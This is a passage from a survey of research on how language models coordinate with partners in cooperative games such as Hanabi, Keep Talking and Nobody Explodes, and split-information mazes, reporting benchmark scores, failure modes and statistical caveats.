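In the original version, only one scheme always earns 10, and it reverses alphabetical order, with C for card 1 and A for card 2. GPT-5.2 found this scheme. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred A for card 1 and B for card 2, which it called natural. That scheme earns 9 on average if both players use it. With some programs following the payoffs and others the alphabet, the average fell to 6.48, making the game harder than one with two best schemes.

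Alphabetical order also doesn't settle which signal goes with which animal. In Cat and Dog, some programs listed the signals as "on, off" and paired "on" with the cat, while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired "off" with the cat. In German, *Hund* comes before *Katze*, so alphabetical order puts the dog first. When Hayler and colleagues translated the game into German, Qwen3-14B removed the wall less often and ended the game more often, although the payoffs were the same.

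They also built a game in which one lever pays 1.01 and another pays slightly less but carries a big red arrow. Either lever is a good choice if both players choose it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably wrote programs that chose the higher-paying lever. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs, and the other models switched between the two. The arrow is the kind of shared cue that Hu and colleagues left out of their lever game. Here the arrow and the payoffs favor different levers, and the players have no agreed way to decide which to follow.

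In Hint-Guess, each card has a number and a letter, and one player (the hinter) shows a card from their own hand to indicate a target card in their partner's hand. Suppose the partner holds 1A and 2B, the target is 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. The hinter can show 3C, and the partner can infer that the target is 2B because the hinter would have shown 1A to indicate 1A. Four models were tested in four such situations, choosing moves as they played. They won every game in three situations and 92% in the hardest, which combines this kind of inference with partial matches. Each model gave hints in only 12 games per situation.

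The rare failures were ones that people would be unlikely to make. In one game, Grok 4.1 Fast showed 1B to indicate 1B. GPT-5.4 had a 1B in its hand but guessed 1A, because it had invented a more efficient code in which 1B meant something else. Agents that wrote programs routinely invented codes like this, sorting both hands and matching cards by position, and they played badly with each other.

Language models also did well in a game where trial-and-error learning often fails. Bob has a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger, and only Alice, standing above, knows which. She can jump, which succeeds only if there is a trampoline and Bob pulls the lever. A sensible Alice would never jump towards a tiger, so if she jumps, Bob can infer that he should pull. Two widely used learning methods usually settle on never jumping and never pulling, because neither player gains by changing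 strategy alone. Several language models worked out the better joint plan from the rules.

Whether models share people's sense of what stands out is less clear. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement by the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If n players answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, that chance is

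Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If ten players split six to four between two answers, the share of pairs whose answers match is (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.47. The main analysis covered seven open models. When told simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When told to coordinate, they stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models favoured options in the middle, while people drew on a wider range of cues, some of them cultural. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant answer raised their agreement to the human level or above. This does not show that a model and a person would match, because the models could agree on one answer and people on another.

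### Keeping track of what the partner knows

A name helps only if the partner knows enough to see its significance. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) tested this with a one-move word game. Each player has a profession, and both see the same four words in different orders. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one loosely suits both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. The players score if they choose the same word.

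In an invented example, a pilot and a gardener try to pick the same word from *runway*, *soil*, *weather* and *time*. If each knows the other's profession, *weather* is the natural choice. If only the pilot knows, the pilot should choose *soil*, because the gardener has no reason to think of flying. If neither knows, both should ignore their own profession and choose *time*. The prompts always make clear who knows what.

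Fourteen models each played 90 games with copies of themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. When neither player knew the other's profession, it struggled unless prompted to first consider the partner's identity and knowledge. Most of the other models, nearly all of them small and open, reached only 20–30% when one player knew more than the other. The better-informed player often chose a word that the partner had no reason to pick. When neither player knew the other's profession, most failures occurred because at least one player chose a word that suited its own.

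Such errors resemble Gemini 3 Pro's in Cat and Dog, where it treated a private association as common ground. The size of the lead is less certain because the game may suit the associations of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also generated the word lists and classified the reasoning. Rocca and colleagues also fixed the correct word for each situation in advance and counted a match on any other word as accidental.

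### A shared text of principles

Other-play relies on a shared training method. As a counterpart for language-model agents, Hayler and colleagues propose a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, that every developer adds to their agent's prompt. Their handwritten version tells the agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To recognise such a convention, the agent checks whether a different signal would have worked equally well and whether two players in identical positions could have swapped roles.

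In Cat and Dog, the text works almost perfectly. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 removed the wall in every game they played with copies of themselves, as did all sixteen pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2. Worked examples from three other games were less reliable. The same pairings averaged 4.3 points with the examples, compared with 5 with the text and 3.3 without help.

Results in the other games are mixed. Among agents that choose moves as they play, the text lowered the failure rate in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in the ten-round game, it did so by making both models stop using signals, and both scored exactly 50, well below their averages without the text. The text does not account for the fact that a signal that is arbitrary in the first round can become reliable once both players have seen it used.

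Having the text can also prevent an arbitrary convention that happens to work. In the altered Tiny Hanabi, the score for programs written by different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10 when those models had the text, which is below the safe score of 8. The score fell because the programs used the alphabet less consistently.

Failure rates alone can be misleading, as in Brittle Bridge, where two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. A collapse carries a 1,000-point penalty. The text raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate from 14% to 30%, because each copy waited for the other to go first and slow crossings count as failures. Yet its average score improved from about −150 to −16, because waiting loses far fewer points than a collapse. Extra caution is worth the delay when a mismatch is disastrous, but not when the players have time to learn from one.

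Hayler and colleagues also searched for a better text automatically. GPT-5.4 proposed changes, Grok 4.1 Fast revised its programs to follow each version, and the search kept versions that improved play between separately written programs. The search used only the games Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The resulting text is a single sentence that tells the agent to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. It is about a third as long as the handwritten version and helped Grok 4.1 Fast more when the model chose moves during play. Gains were modest when different models played together. The approach also depends on competing developers agreeing to use the same text.

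### Separating understanding from planning

Agashe and colleagues isolated the parts of teamwork by stopping larger games at difficult moments and asking the model questions. Their benchmark, released in 2023 and published in 2025, has 66 such moments from Hanabi, *Overcooked* and two chase games. Each moment has three multiple-choice questions, for 198 in all. One tests whether the model understands the situation, such as how many onions a pot still needs. Another is about the partner's intentions or needs, and the last is about what to do next.

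One question about a partner's needs is set at the start of a game of Hanabi. The partner holds a red 3, a white 1, a green 3, a white 4 and a blue 4, but can't see them. The model has to choose a hint that will let the partner play a card. A hint about 1s works because it marks only the white 1, and any 1 is playable at the start. A hint about white cards would also mark the white 4, which isn't playable yet.

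GPT-4-turbo, the best model in the test, answered more than 80% of the questions about the situation correctly but fewer than 40% of those about the next move. It and GPT-4o did fairly well on questions about the partner, while some open models did worse than random guessing on the next move. A model can correctly identify the rules, and often its partner's goals, and still choose a poor move. These scores are for models from early 2024 and before, but Gemini 3 Pro did much the same in Cat and Dog when it identified the safe option and rejected it.

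Prompting a model to interpret its partner before acting may help. In a chase game where two players repair generators and try to escape a pursuer, GPT-4-turbo succeeded in five of six attempts with this step and three of six without it. Each set of six included three attempts from each of two starting positions.

Agashe and colleagues concluded that language models cope well with unfamiliar partners, which seems to contradict the Cat and Dog results. The partners explain much of the difference. In Hanabi, the models played with a trained agent designed to give literal hints and avoid private codes. In Overcooked, everyone can see the whole kitchen, so a player can often choose a useful job without interpreting a signal. Players in Cat and Dog have neither of these advantages.

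### From two moves to a small card game

Hayler and colleagues regard success in their games as necessary but not sufficient for reliable coordination in the real world. It may not even be necessary for partners who meet repeatedly, since Grok 4.1 Fast failed in more than half of its single rounds of Cat and Dog but did very well over ten rounds. The games don't test long-term planning, and they only partly show why a model failed. A model that signals may have reasoned badly about its partner or never noticed that no convention existed.

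The researchers used a small version of Hanabi, with three colours, three ranks, three hints and one life, to see whether the same mistakes occur in a longer game. A trained agent averages 7.7 out of a possible 9. The language models scored well below that, and neither version of the shared text improved their scores.

Most failures again came from conventions that only one player was following. In one game, GPT-5.2 held two 1s that it could not see. The older was a yellow 1, useless because the team had already played one, and the newer was a playable red 1. Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint about 1s to point out the red card, but the hint marked both. Like many experienced human players, GPT-5.2 assumed that a good partner would never mark a useless card, so it took both cards to be playable and played the older one. The team lost its only life, and the game ended with a score of zero.

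## Hanabi: reading intentions from sparse hints

One misread hint ended that game because the team had only one life. The full version of Hanabi is more forgiving, with three lives. It is for two to five players and uses 50 cards and eight hint tokens. Each of the five colours has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Its score is the sum of the top cards, so a perfect game earns 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, five each in teams of two or three and four each in larger teams.

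On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses a token and must identify every card of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. A discard gives the team a token back. A played card is added to its stack if it is the next one needed; otherwise, the team loses a life. After a play or a discard, the player draws a new card without seeing it. The game ends when the team has lost all its lives or completed every stack, or one round after the deck runs out.

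### One hint, two readings

Suppose Anna and Ben have built the red stack up to 2, and Ben's oldest card is a red 3. Anna gives a hint about red, which marks only that card. Taken literally, the hint means that this card is red and his other four are not. If Ben sees no red cards in the discard pile or in Anna's hand, his card could be any of the eight that remain: two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 3 fits on the stack, so based on the literal meaning alone, playing the card has a 2/8, or 25%, chance of success.

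Ben can also consider why Anna spent a token on that card. If both of them treat a hint about a single card as an invitation to play it, he can conclude that it is the red 3 and play it.

Other players normally discard their oldest unmarked card, so they take a hint about that card as a warning to keep it. If Ben reads Anna's hint this way, he will suspect that the card is the red 5, which has no second copy. He will keep it, and the team will have used a token without scoring. The opposite mistake is worse. If Anna marks the red 5 to protect it and Ben plays it, the team loses a life and the only red 5, which limits its score to 24.

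### Early results

The first language models to play Hanabi had trouble with much simpler decisions. *LLMARENA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) paired copies of each of 14 models and counted the moves of seven. Most of the seven gave plenty of hints but rarely discarded cards to recover hint tokens, and then played cards they knew too little about. Larger models were not reliably better. On a scale where GPT-4 scores 100, the 7-billion-parameter version of AgentLM scored 98 and the 13-billion version scored 22.

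Training small models on the game had limited benefit. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) trained versions of BERT, an older type of language model, to choose moves. They averaged about 10 points out of 25, and larger versions did no better.

By 2025, some models played clearly better than others. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, each in teams of two to five copies of itself. OpenAI's o1 averaged 16.4 points in pairs and 14.2 in teams of five, while GPT-4o averaged 6.6 and 4.6. Yao and colleagues collected 54,977 games played by people, who typically scored between 15 and 25. They concluded that no model reached the first quartile of human scores, which three-quarters of the human games exceed.

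### Seventeen models and three prompts

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and better documented test of 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each team had two to five copies of one model, and each copy chose its own moves. At every team size, each model played ten games from the same ten random seeds, so that no model got easier shuffles. A team that lost all its lives kept its points, whereas Bard and colleagues gave such teams zero.

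The researchers wrote three prompts, named after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories. Suppose a player holds a yellow 2 and a red 5, and a teammate gives a hint about red. The minimal prompt, Watson, records that the second card is red. The Sherlock prompt also records that the first card is not red, and it lists the colours and ranks that each card in every hand could still have. It includes strategy advice and an instruction to estimate probabilities before moving. The third prompt, Mycroft, leaves these deductions to the model. On each turn, the model writes down its estimate of what every player knows, and on its next turn it gets these notes back, along with its previous move and the reasons it gave. Each player keeps separate notes, so teammates' notes can disagree about what someone knows.

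The results depended heavily on whether a model was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Players | Typical score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Most non-reasoning models, minimal prompt | below 10 |
| Most reasoning models, minimal prompt | above 13 |
| Best reasoning models, deductions supplied | about 15–18 |
| R3D2, an agent trained on Hanabi, self-play | at least 20 in teams of two to four, about 18 in teams of five |
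| Experienced human players | about 18–23 |
| Trained agents that also search ahead, self-play | above 23 |

Ramesh and colleagues compared the models' scores with those from 80,699 human games logged on BoardGameGeek, a website for board-game enthusiasts. The best models scored at about the first quartile, below the median. These players may be stronger than typical ones, because people who log their games are probably keener than average, and many will have played with the same friends before and had time to settle on conventions.

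Scores tended to fall as teams grew. In a larger team, a useful message may need two hints from different players. One player marks a teammate's 2s, another marks the green cards, and the teammate can then identify the green 2. The second player has to recognize that the teammate still needs to know the card's color.

The models also played in different styles, even with identical instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then became cautious, sometimes too late. Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing lives, and its scores varied less. Some weaker models misunderstood the scoring. One played a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2, expecting to gain three points.

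### More information does not always help

Nearly all the reasoning models did better with the Sherlock prompt than with the minimal one. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points on average, though o4-mini gained only 0.6. Every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3 did worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost 4.1 points and Grok-3 lost 3.9.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the instruction to calculate probabilities confused these models, which did well enough with simple rules such as always making the safe play. Answering in the wrong order may also have hurt their performance. Models such as GPT-4.1 sometimes rated the possible moves before reasoning about them, and a bad rating then skewed the reasoning.

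It is also unclear whether the supplied deductions are what helped the reasoning models. In a separate experiment, Grok-3-mini played one five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 points with the minimal prompt and 14.5 with the SPIN-Bench prompt, which includes deductions listing the possible cards. When the researchers removed those deductions, the average rose to 15.4. With the Sherlock prompt, which restores the deductions and tells it to calculate with them, the model averaged 16.1. With ten runs of one deal, differences of a point or so could easily be chance. Still, most of the gain over the minimal prompt does not seem to require the deductions.

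Extra model calls helped little once the prompt was good. Ramesh and colleagues let Grok-3-mini propose five moves on each turn and pick the best. This raised scores by about 1.5 points with the minimal prompt in teams of three to five, but by only 0.1 with the Sherlock prompt, because the five proposals were often the same move.

They then gave five copies different jobs and had a sixth choose among their suggestions. One copy had to infer the teammates' intentions from their earlier moves. In two-player games, its guesses made the results very uneven, with one game reaching 23 points and a few others ending below 10, and the researchers removed it from the two-player version. Inferring intentions can evidently produce an excellent game, but a wrong guess about a partner can hurt the score more than taking hints literally.

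### Keeping one's own record

A human player has to remember which hints each player has received, which is difficult and tedious because a typical game lasts more than 60 turns. The cards also shift position when a player plays or discards one, so a hint that the third card is red may later apply to the second.

The four best reasoning models all scored lower with the Mycroft prompt, which made them keep this record themselves, than with the Sherlock prompt. Averaged over the four team sizes, o3 lost about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini lost 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7. The o4-mini average fell from about 15 points to 11.3.

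To see whether bad notes were responsible, Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini compare the notes from five-player games with the game software's own record. On a scale where 1 is best, Grok-3-mini's notes were rated 0.46 overall and o4-mini's 0.25. Grok-3-mini also lost fewer points, which fits the explanation, but two models are too few to establish it, and o4-mini was also the judge.

Some mistakes in Hanabi that look like poor teamwork come from losing track of what teammates know. A player who forgets that a teammate already knows about a card will waste a hint token on it, however well that player understands hints.

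### One stronger player among weaker ones

All these scores come from self-play. For a cross-play test, Ramesh and colleagues chose two models with very different Mycroft averages, Grok-3-mini at 14.9 and o4-mini at 11.3. Each mixed team had one Grok-3-mini player and one to four o4-mini players. The mixed teams scored between the two models' self-play scores. Even in teams of five, where Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

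Unlike the scores of Hu and colleagues' self-play agents, the language models' scores did not collapse with an unfamiliar partner. One likely reason is that language models mostly give hints for their plain meaning, which a stranger can also use. The game's three lives also help, since a single clash of conventions rarely ends the game.

However, the test covers only one pair of models, and no team had two Grok-3-minis among several o4-minis. All the players shared one harness, including the prompt and the format of their notes. An intermediate score also doesn't show that any player adapted to its partners, since a player that wastes fewer lives and hints will help any team, even if it treats every partner alike. Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary when they discuss the experiment, but in their abstract they say more broadly that cross-play improves smoothly with a model's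 ability.

### Three tests of DeepSeek R1

Published Hanabi scores for the same model can differ by more than the gap between a weak model and a strong one. In two-player games, DeepSeek R1 averaged 6.0 points in Yao and colleagues' test and 14.2 with the minimal prompt in Ramesh and colleagues' test.

The prompt alone is an unlikely explanation, since the SPIN-Bench prompt worked better than the minimal one for Grok-3-mini. Chance may explain more. R1 also did well with larger teams in Yao and colleagues' test, averaging 16.0, 11.3 and 13.0 points with three, four and five players. They called its results erratic but did not report how many games it played. R1's four averages are all consistent with three games each, whereas every other model's averages are multiples of 0.2, as they would be after five games.

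With so few games, one very low score can change the average a lot. In the Grok-3-mini experiment, a single early loss with 3 points lowered the ten-game average from 13.2 to 12.2. In a set of three games, the same loss would have lowered it to 9.8.

R1's score was different again in a third test. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reported that R1 scored 30 out of 100 in teams of five, or 7.5 on the usual scale, the highest of the 14 models tested. Four very different models, including R1, all averaged 26 rounds per game, so a limit on game length may have lowered their scores. Rankings within each test are informative, but scores from different tests aren't directly comparable.

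None of these scores shows how well the strongest models of late 2026 play the full game. SPIN-Bench's online ranking adds only o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, both from 2025, to the original list. The three-colour results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are a poor substitute, because a single mistake has much more severe consequences in that version.

### Asking players what a hint meant

To measure directly whether players understood each other, Liang and colleagues had players write down their reason for each hint and predict how the teammate would interpret the hint. The teammate then wrote what it thought the hint was for. After the game, another language model compared these statements. The first-order score measured how closely the teammate's interpretation matched the reason, and the second-order score measured how closely it matched the prediction.

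All 14 models scored higher for interpreting hints (first-order) than for predicting how hints would be interpreted (second-order). DeepSeek R1, for example, scored 87 on the first and 68 on the second. Across the models, first-order scores also correlated more strongly with points in the game (0.76, against 0.58 for second-order scores). Liang and colleagues concluded that developers should concentrate on teaching models to interpret their partners.

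That conclusion needs more evidence. With only 14 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.92 for the first correlation and from about 0.07 to 0.85 for the second, so the difference could be due to chance in the selection of models. Stronger models probably do better at everything, including explaining hints, which would produce a correlation even if understanding hints contributed little to the score.

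Individual models' scores for interpreting hints are only loosely connected to their game scores. Llama 3.3 70B scored 82 for interpreting hints but earned only 7 points out of 100 in the game, while Qwen3-30B scored 73 for interpretation and earned nearly 20. A player can correctly explain what a teammate wanted and still play the wrong card. Similarly, in Agashe and colleagues' questions, GPT-4-turbo was better at understanding situations than at choosing moves.

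### Training a small model on rated moves

Ramesh and colleagues also used their recorded games to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, the model made an elementary mistake about what its partner could see. In one opening position, the partner held a yellow 1 and a white 1, so a hint about 1s would have marked two playable cards. The model reasoned that its partner already knew its own hand and that any hint would therefore be redundant, and it gave a hint about 3s instead.

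The researchers first trained the model to imitate games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini. After this training, it gave the hint about 1s, and its partner played one of them on the next turn. It still explained the move wrongly, saying that the hint would mark only the yellow 1. The model's average score rose by about 21%, mostly in teams of two and three. In larger teams, it sometimes became overconfident and lost its lives early.

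Learning from rated moves worked much better. In a dataset called HanabiRewards, every legal move in a position has a rating from −1 to 1. The researchers used positions and ratings from o3. They started again from the original model and had it answer each position 16 times. Each answer received the rating of the move it chose, and training made the higher-rated answers among the 16 more likely. The model therefore got feedback on every move, so training didn't depend on identifying which of 60 turns had lost the game.

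With the Sherlock prompt, the average score rose 156%, from about 4.8 to 12.3. With the Mycroft prompt, it rose from about 1.7 to 8.3, although the model was not rewarded for keeping accurate notes. In both cases, the small model's final score was roughly 3 points below o4-mini's.

These tests used different deals from the training games, which rules out simple memorisation of the cards. But they included only five games per team size, and o4-mini had played other deals, so the 3-point gap is approximate. The small model also beat GPT-4.1 by 4.2 points with the Sherlock prompt. That lead overstates its advantage, because the GPT-4.1 models score an average of 2.4 points lower with this prompt than with the minimal one.

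The ratings are o3's opinions and may be wrong. A model trained only to match them has no obvious way to play much better than o3. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that a rater that could see the player's own cards would give better feedback.

A group guessing game tested whether the training had taught anything beyond Hanabi. Ten copies of the model each choose a number, and the sum has to match a hidden target within 50 rounds. The copies aren't told each other's choices or the number of players, only whether the total was too high or too low. The untrained model's teams won 61.0% of 200 games, and the trained model's teams won 73.0%. A second run gave 60.5% and 71.5%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

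| Other tests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about events in long texts, shortest version | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| The same, longest version | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Following detailed instructions | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 48.7% | 50.0% |

The improvement on long texts may come from practice at keeping notes over many turns. The gain in following instructions is smaller than the measurement error. The guessing game is the best evidence that some cooperative skill carried over, but players can also win it by adjusting their numbers more carefully, without thinking about their teammates. Training a second copy of the model for the same length of time on a single-player game would help separate these explanations.

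## Games in which each player holds part of the information

Hanabi allows so few hints that players have to infer each other's intentions. Other cooperative games let players talk freely but show each of them only part of the information the team needs. A player then has to ask for the missing part and describe things in words the partner will understand.

In the 2015 video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, one player (the Defuser) sees and can handle a bomb covered in puzzles. The other (the Expert) has the manual for solving the puzzles but can't see the bomb. The manual's rules are arbitrary, so knowledge of real bombs doesn't help. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) turns the game into a test for language models that can read images. An earlier benchmark, COMMA (Ossowski and colleagues, 2025), uses puzzles inspired by the same game. To study communication alone, it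 leaves out the time limit, the three-dimensional bomb and the combination of several puzzles, all of which GPTNT keeps.

### An exchange about four wires

Suppose one puzzle is a row of four wires, two of them red. The Defuser zooms in and lists the colours from top to bottom. The Expert identifies the puzzle from this description and finds the right page, where the rule for four wires depends on whether the bomb's serial number ends in an odd digit. The Defuser hasn't mentioned the serial number, because nothing about the wires suggests it matters, so the Expert has to ask.

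The Defuser zooms out, turns the bomb until the serial number comes into view, and reports that it ends in 7. The Expert says to cut the last red wire. The Defuser turns the bomb back and cuts it, and a green light confirms the solution. A wrong cut would have counted as a strike, and the third strike ends the game.

A model playing the Defuser normally gets only the current screenshot and the previous one. It can use what it saw earlier only if somebody wrote it down.

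### The running clock and the paused clock

Parekh and colleagues ran the game in two ways. With a running clock, the bomb's timer counts down while the models write and neither player waits for the other, so long messages and slow replies use up the team's time, as they would with a human partner. With a paused clock, the game freezes while a model writes, the players take turns, and each of the Defuser's turns takes three seconds off the timer.

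The main test has ten missions from the second and third of the game's seven difficulty levels. Each mission has three or four puzzles, 34 in all. Five models attempted every mission once, each with a copy of itself as partner: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two smaller open models, Qwen3.5 (27B) and InternVL 3.5 (38B).

When missions were timed, no model completed one, and the five models together solved 15 puzzles. Ten pairs of people played the same missions and, on average, completed 2.8 missions and solved 20.8 puzzles. The best pair completed six missions, while the weakest completed none but solved 18 puzzles, more than all the models combined. Nine of the 20 people had never played the game, and no pair had two experienced players.

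Even with the clock paused, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 completed only one mission each, and the other three models completed none. The researchers then made the task easier by putting a single puzzle on each bomb, with ten bombs for each of eleven puzzle types.

| | Running clock | Paused clock |
|---|---|---|
| Missions completed, best model | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Single puzzles solved, average | 9.5% | 24.4% |
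| Single puzzles solved, best model | 14.5% | 39.1% |
| Failed missions that ended in a third strike | 34% | 50% |

### Running out of time and making mistakes

A team that runs out of time may have been solving the puzzle correctly. The clearest case is Passwords, a puzzle in which the Defuser clicks through letters until they spell a valid word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved two of ten with the clock running and all ten with it paused. It needed about 44 clicks on average but managed only about 34 before time ran out.

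Strikes caused only 10% of GPT-5.2's failed missions when the clock was running, but 67% when it was paused. The time limit had been ending missions before the model made mistakes it would otherwise have gone on to make.

In games where time ran out, the Defuser typically spent about twice as large a share of the game moving around the bomb as in other games, while the Expert waited more and more. Teams that reached three strikes exchanged more messages than successful teams but rarely recovered from a mistake. In the single-puzzle games with the paused clock, 56% of teams got at least one strike, and the most common event after a strike was another strike. Parekh and colleagues could not tell whether the models failed to notice the strike or noticed it and repeated the same faulty reasoning.

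The models probably make some mistakes because they seldom notice that an instruction is ambiguous. When researchers showed them screenshots with questions that could refer to several parts of the bomb, the models recognised the ambiguity only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 12.1%. When a question referred to something that wasn't there, the models noticed 68.4% of the time. A Defuser who sees two red wires is therefore likely to act on an instruction to cut "the red wire" without asking which one.

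The models also had trouble with puzzles that require a player to combine information from several turns. Even with the clock paused, they solved only 4–6% of the puzzles involving a growing sequence of colours, a maze, a message in Morse code or a running count of wires. They did much better on Memory (44%), a puzzle that people find demanding, because the Defuser reports every number to the Expert, so the conversation serves as a written record.

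### How much of the difficulty comes from the partner

Parekh and colleagues gave one model both the bomb and the manual. They also tested each model with the bomb alone, to see how much of the manual it remembered from training. The results below are for single puzzles with the clock paused.

| Puzzles solved | Two copies | One model, bomb and manual | One model, bomb only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 40.0% | 26.4% |
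| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 34.5% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 12.7% | 11.8% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 12.7% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.9% | 24.5% | 11.8% |
| **Average** | 24.4% | 25.1% | 16.9% |

On average, a single model with all the information did hardly better than two copies of the same model working together, and only Qwen3.5 gained much. The low scores in this game therefore reflect difficulty with the puzzles at least as much as with teamwork. Parekh and colleagues conclude that communication is itself a source of error, because single models averaged 25.1% and all 25 pairings of the five models averaged 20.9%, but most of those pairings combine different models.

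The average also combines opposite effects. A single model did better than paired copies on the simple wire puzzles (70% against 48%), where a partner mostly adds chances for misunderstanding. It did worse on Memory (24% against 44%), where having to report everything to a partner helps.

Working with a different model more clearly lowers performance. The 20 mixed pairs average 20.0%, 4.4 points lower than pairs of copies. Every model plays each role equally often in both sets, so the gap doesn't come from weaker models appearing more often in one of them. The gap is much wider on the Keypad puzzle, where the Defuser has to describe unfamiliar symbols. Copies solved 36% of these puzzles and mixed pairs solved 16.5%, though the figure for copies rests on only 50 games. When the researchers asked the models to describe the symbols, different models gave different descriptions in more than half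 of the cases. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash called one symbol a smiley face, and Qwen3.5 called it a magnet.

The choice of Defuser mattered more than the choice of Expert. Average success ranged from 8.9% to 31.5% depending on which model was the Defuser, and from 15.5% to 28.0% depending on which was the Expert. The best pairing, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Defuser and Gemini 3 Flash as Expert, solved 40.9% of the puzzles. Sonnet paired with a copy of itself solved 39.1%, so the difference is too small to show that Sonnet and Gemini work especially well together.

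### Remembered manuals and other limits

The manual has been online since 2015, and the last column of the table shows that the models have learned some of it. An agent that acts at random solves 2.7% of the puzzles, while the models averaged 16.9% without the manual or a partner. GPT-5.2 solved all ten of the simple wire puzzles without either, but only six with a copy of itself and the manual. Some successes in the main test may therefore come more from memory than from communication. Parekh and colleagues suggest randomising the rules, which would remove this advantage.

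The researchers treat the scores with the paused clock as an upper limit on what each pair can do without time pressure. That limit applies only to models with extended reasoning switched off. In early trials, models often used more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, which takes about a minute, so the researchers disabled extended reasoning and limited each response to 1,000 tokens. The delay is a good reason to do this only when the clock is running. With the clock paused, a model that could think for longer might solve many more puzzles.

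The human scores are also only a rough comparison, because the people spoke to each other while the models typed. Speech lets a partner interrupt, whereas typing leaves a record and avoids confusion between words that sound alike. But speech alone does not seem to solve the models' problems. In *Keep Generating and Nobody Explodes*, Sato, Hentona and colleagues used a real-time voice model as the Expert in the same game, as a stand-in for technical support by telephone. All 27 attempts failed. The model often forgot what it had heard, gave wrong instructions or ignored facts already established in the conversation.

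Each of the five models attempted each mission only once, except that Qwen3.5 also played the easiest mission 50 times with the clock running. It never succeeded in those 50 games, so its success rate there is below about 6% with 95% confidence. GPTNT's GitHub page has a place for submissions but showed no scores for newer models in August 2026, so it is unknown how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

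### Two halves of a maze

*The Collaboration Gap* gives stronger evidence of a problem with teamwork, because many of the models tested solved the mazes almost perfectly alone but did much worse on the same mazes when paired with a copy of themselves, with each copy holding half of the map. The mazes are six-by-six grids with a shortest route of about seven to nine steps, and the agents have up to 50 turns to agree on their moves.

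Teams get credit for partial progress. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the team's last valid position is *b* steps from the goal, the score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. A team that gets within two steps of the goal on an eight-step route scores 0.75. A team that ends further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

The two copies of Grok 3 that used coordinates in opposite orders meant different positions by (1,2). Agreeing on the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) didn't reveal the mismatch, because those coordinates are the same in either order.

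OpenAI's o3 avoids this trouble by opening with a full description of its coordinate system, its starting position and the information it needs. GPT-4.1 mini explains what the symbols on its map mean but doesn't propose a way to refer to squares. Together, the two models scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the second case, o3 partly copied its partner's style. It still proposed coordinates, but it no longer tried to establish the whole map and planned only a step or so ahead.

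This effect also improved weaker teams. When o3 wrote the opening message and a weaker model replaced it for the rest of the game, scores rose substantially for both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote the message, so it could not have given away the solution. When o3 joined after two weak models had talked for several turns, it helped less the longer they had talked.

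Good partners also challenge each other. In one game, Grok 3 mini proposed a correct move and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected. Grok 3 mini reviewed what each of them could see, checked whether they now agreed, and got Gemini to accept the move. Grok 3 mini was one of the best collaborators in the test and scored higher than the larger Grok 3. Small models like GPT-5 nano that had been trained to imitate larger ones tended to lose the most performance when they had to work with a copy of themselves.

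### When a short message leaves out too much

Agents in the maze can write as much as they like. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) asked what agents should send if messages have to be very short. An agent could name the move that currently looks best or give a probability for each possible move.

A small example of theirs shows what the first option can lose. Alice and Bob have to choose between actions 1 and 0. Three fair coins each come up +1 or −1, and Alice sees the first and third (b₁ and b₃) while Bob sees the second (b₂). The probability that action 1 is correct is

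½ + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

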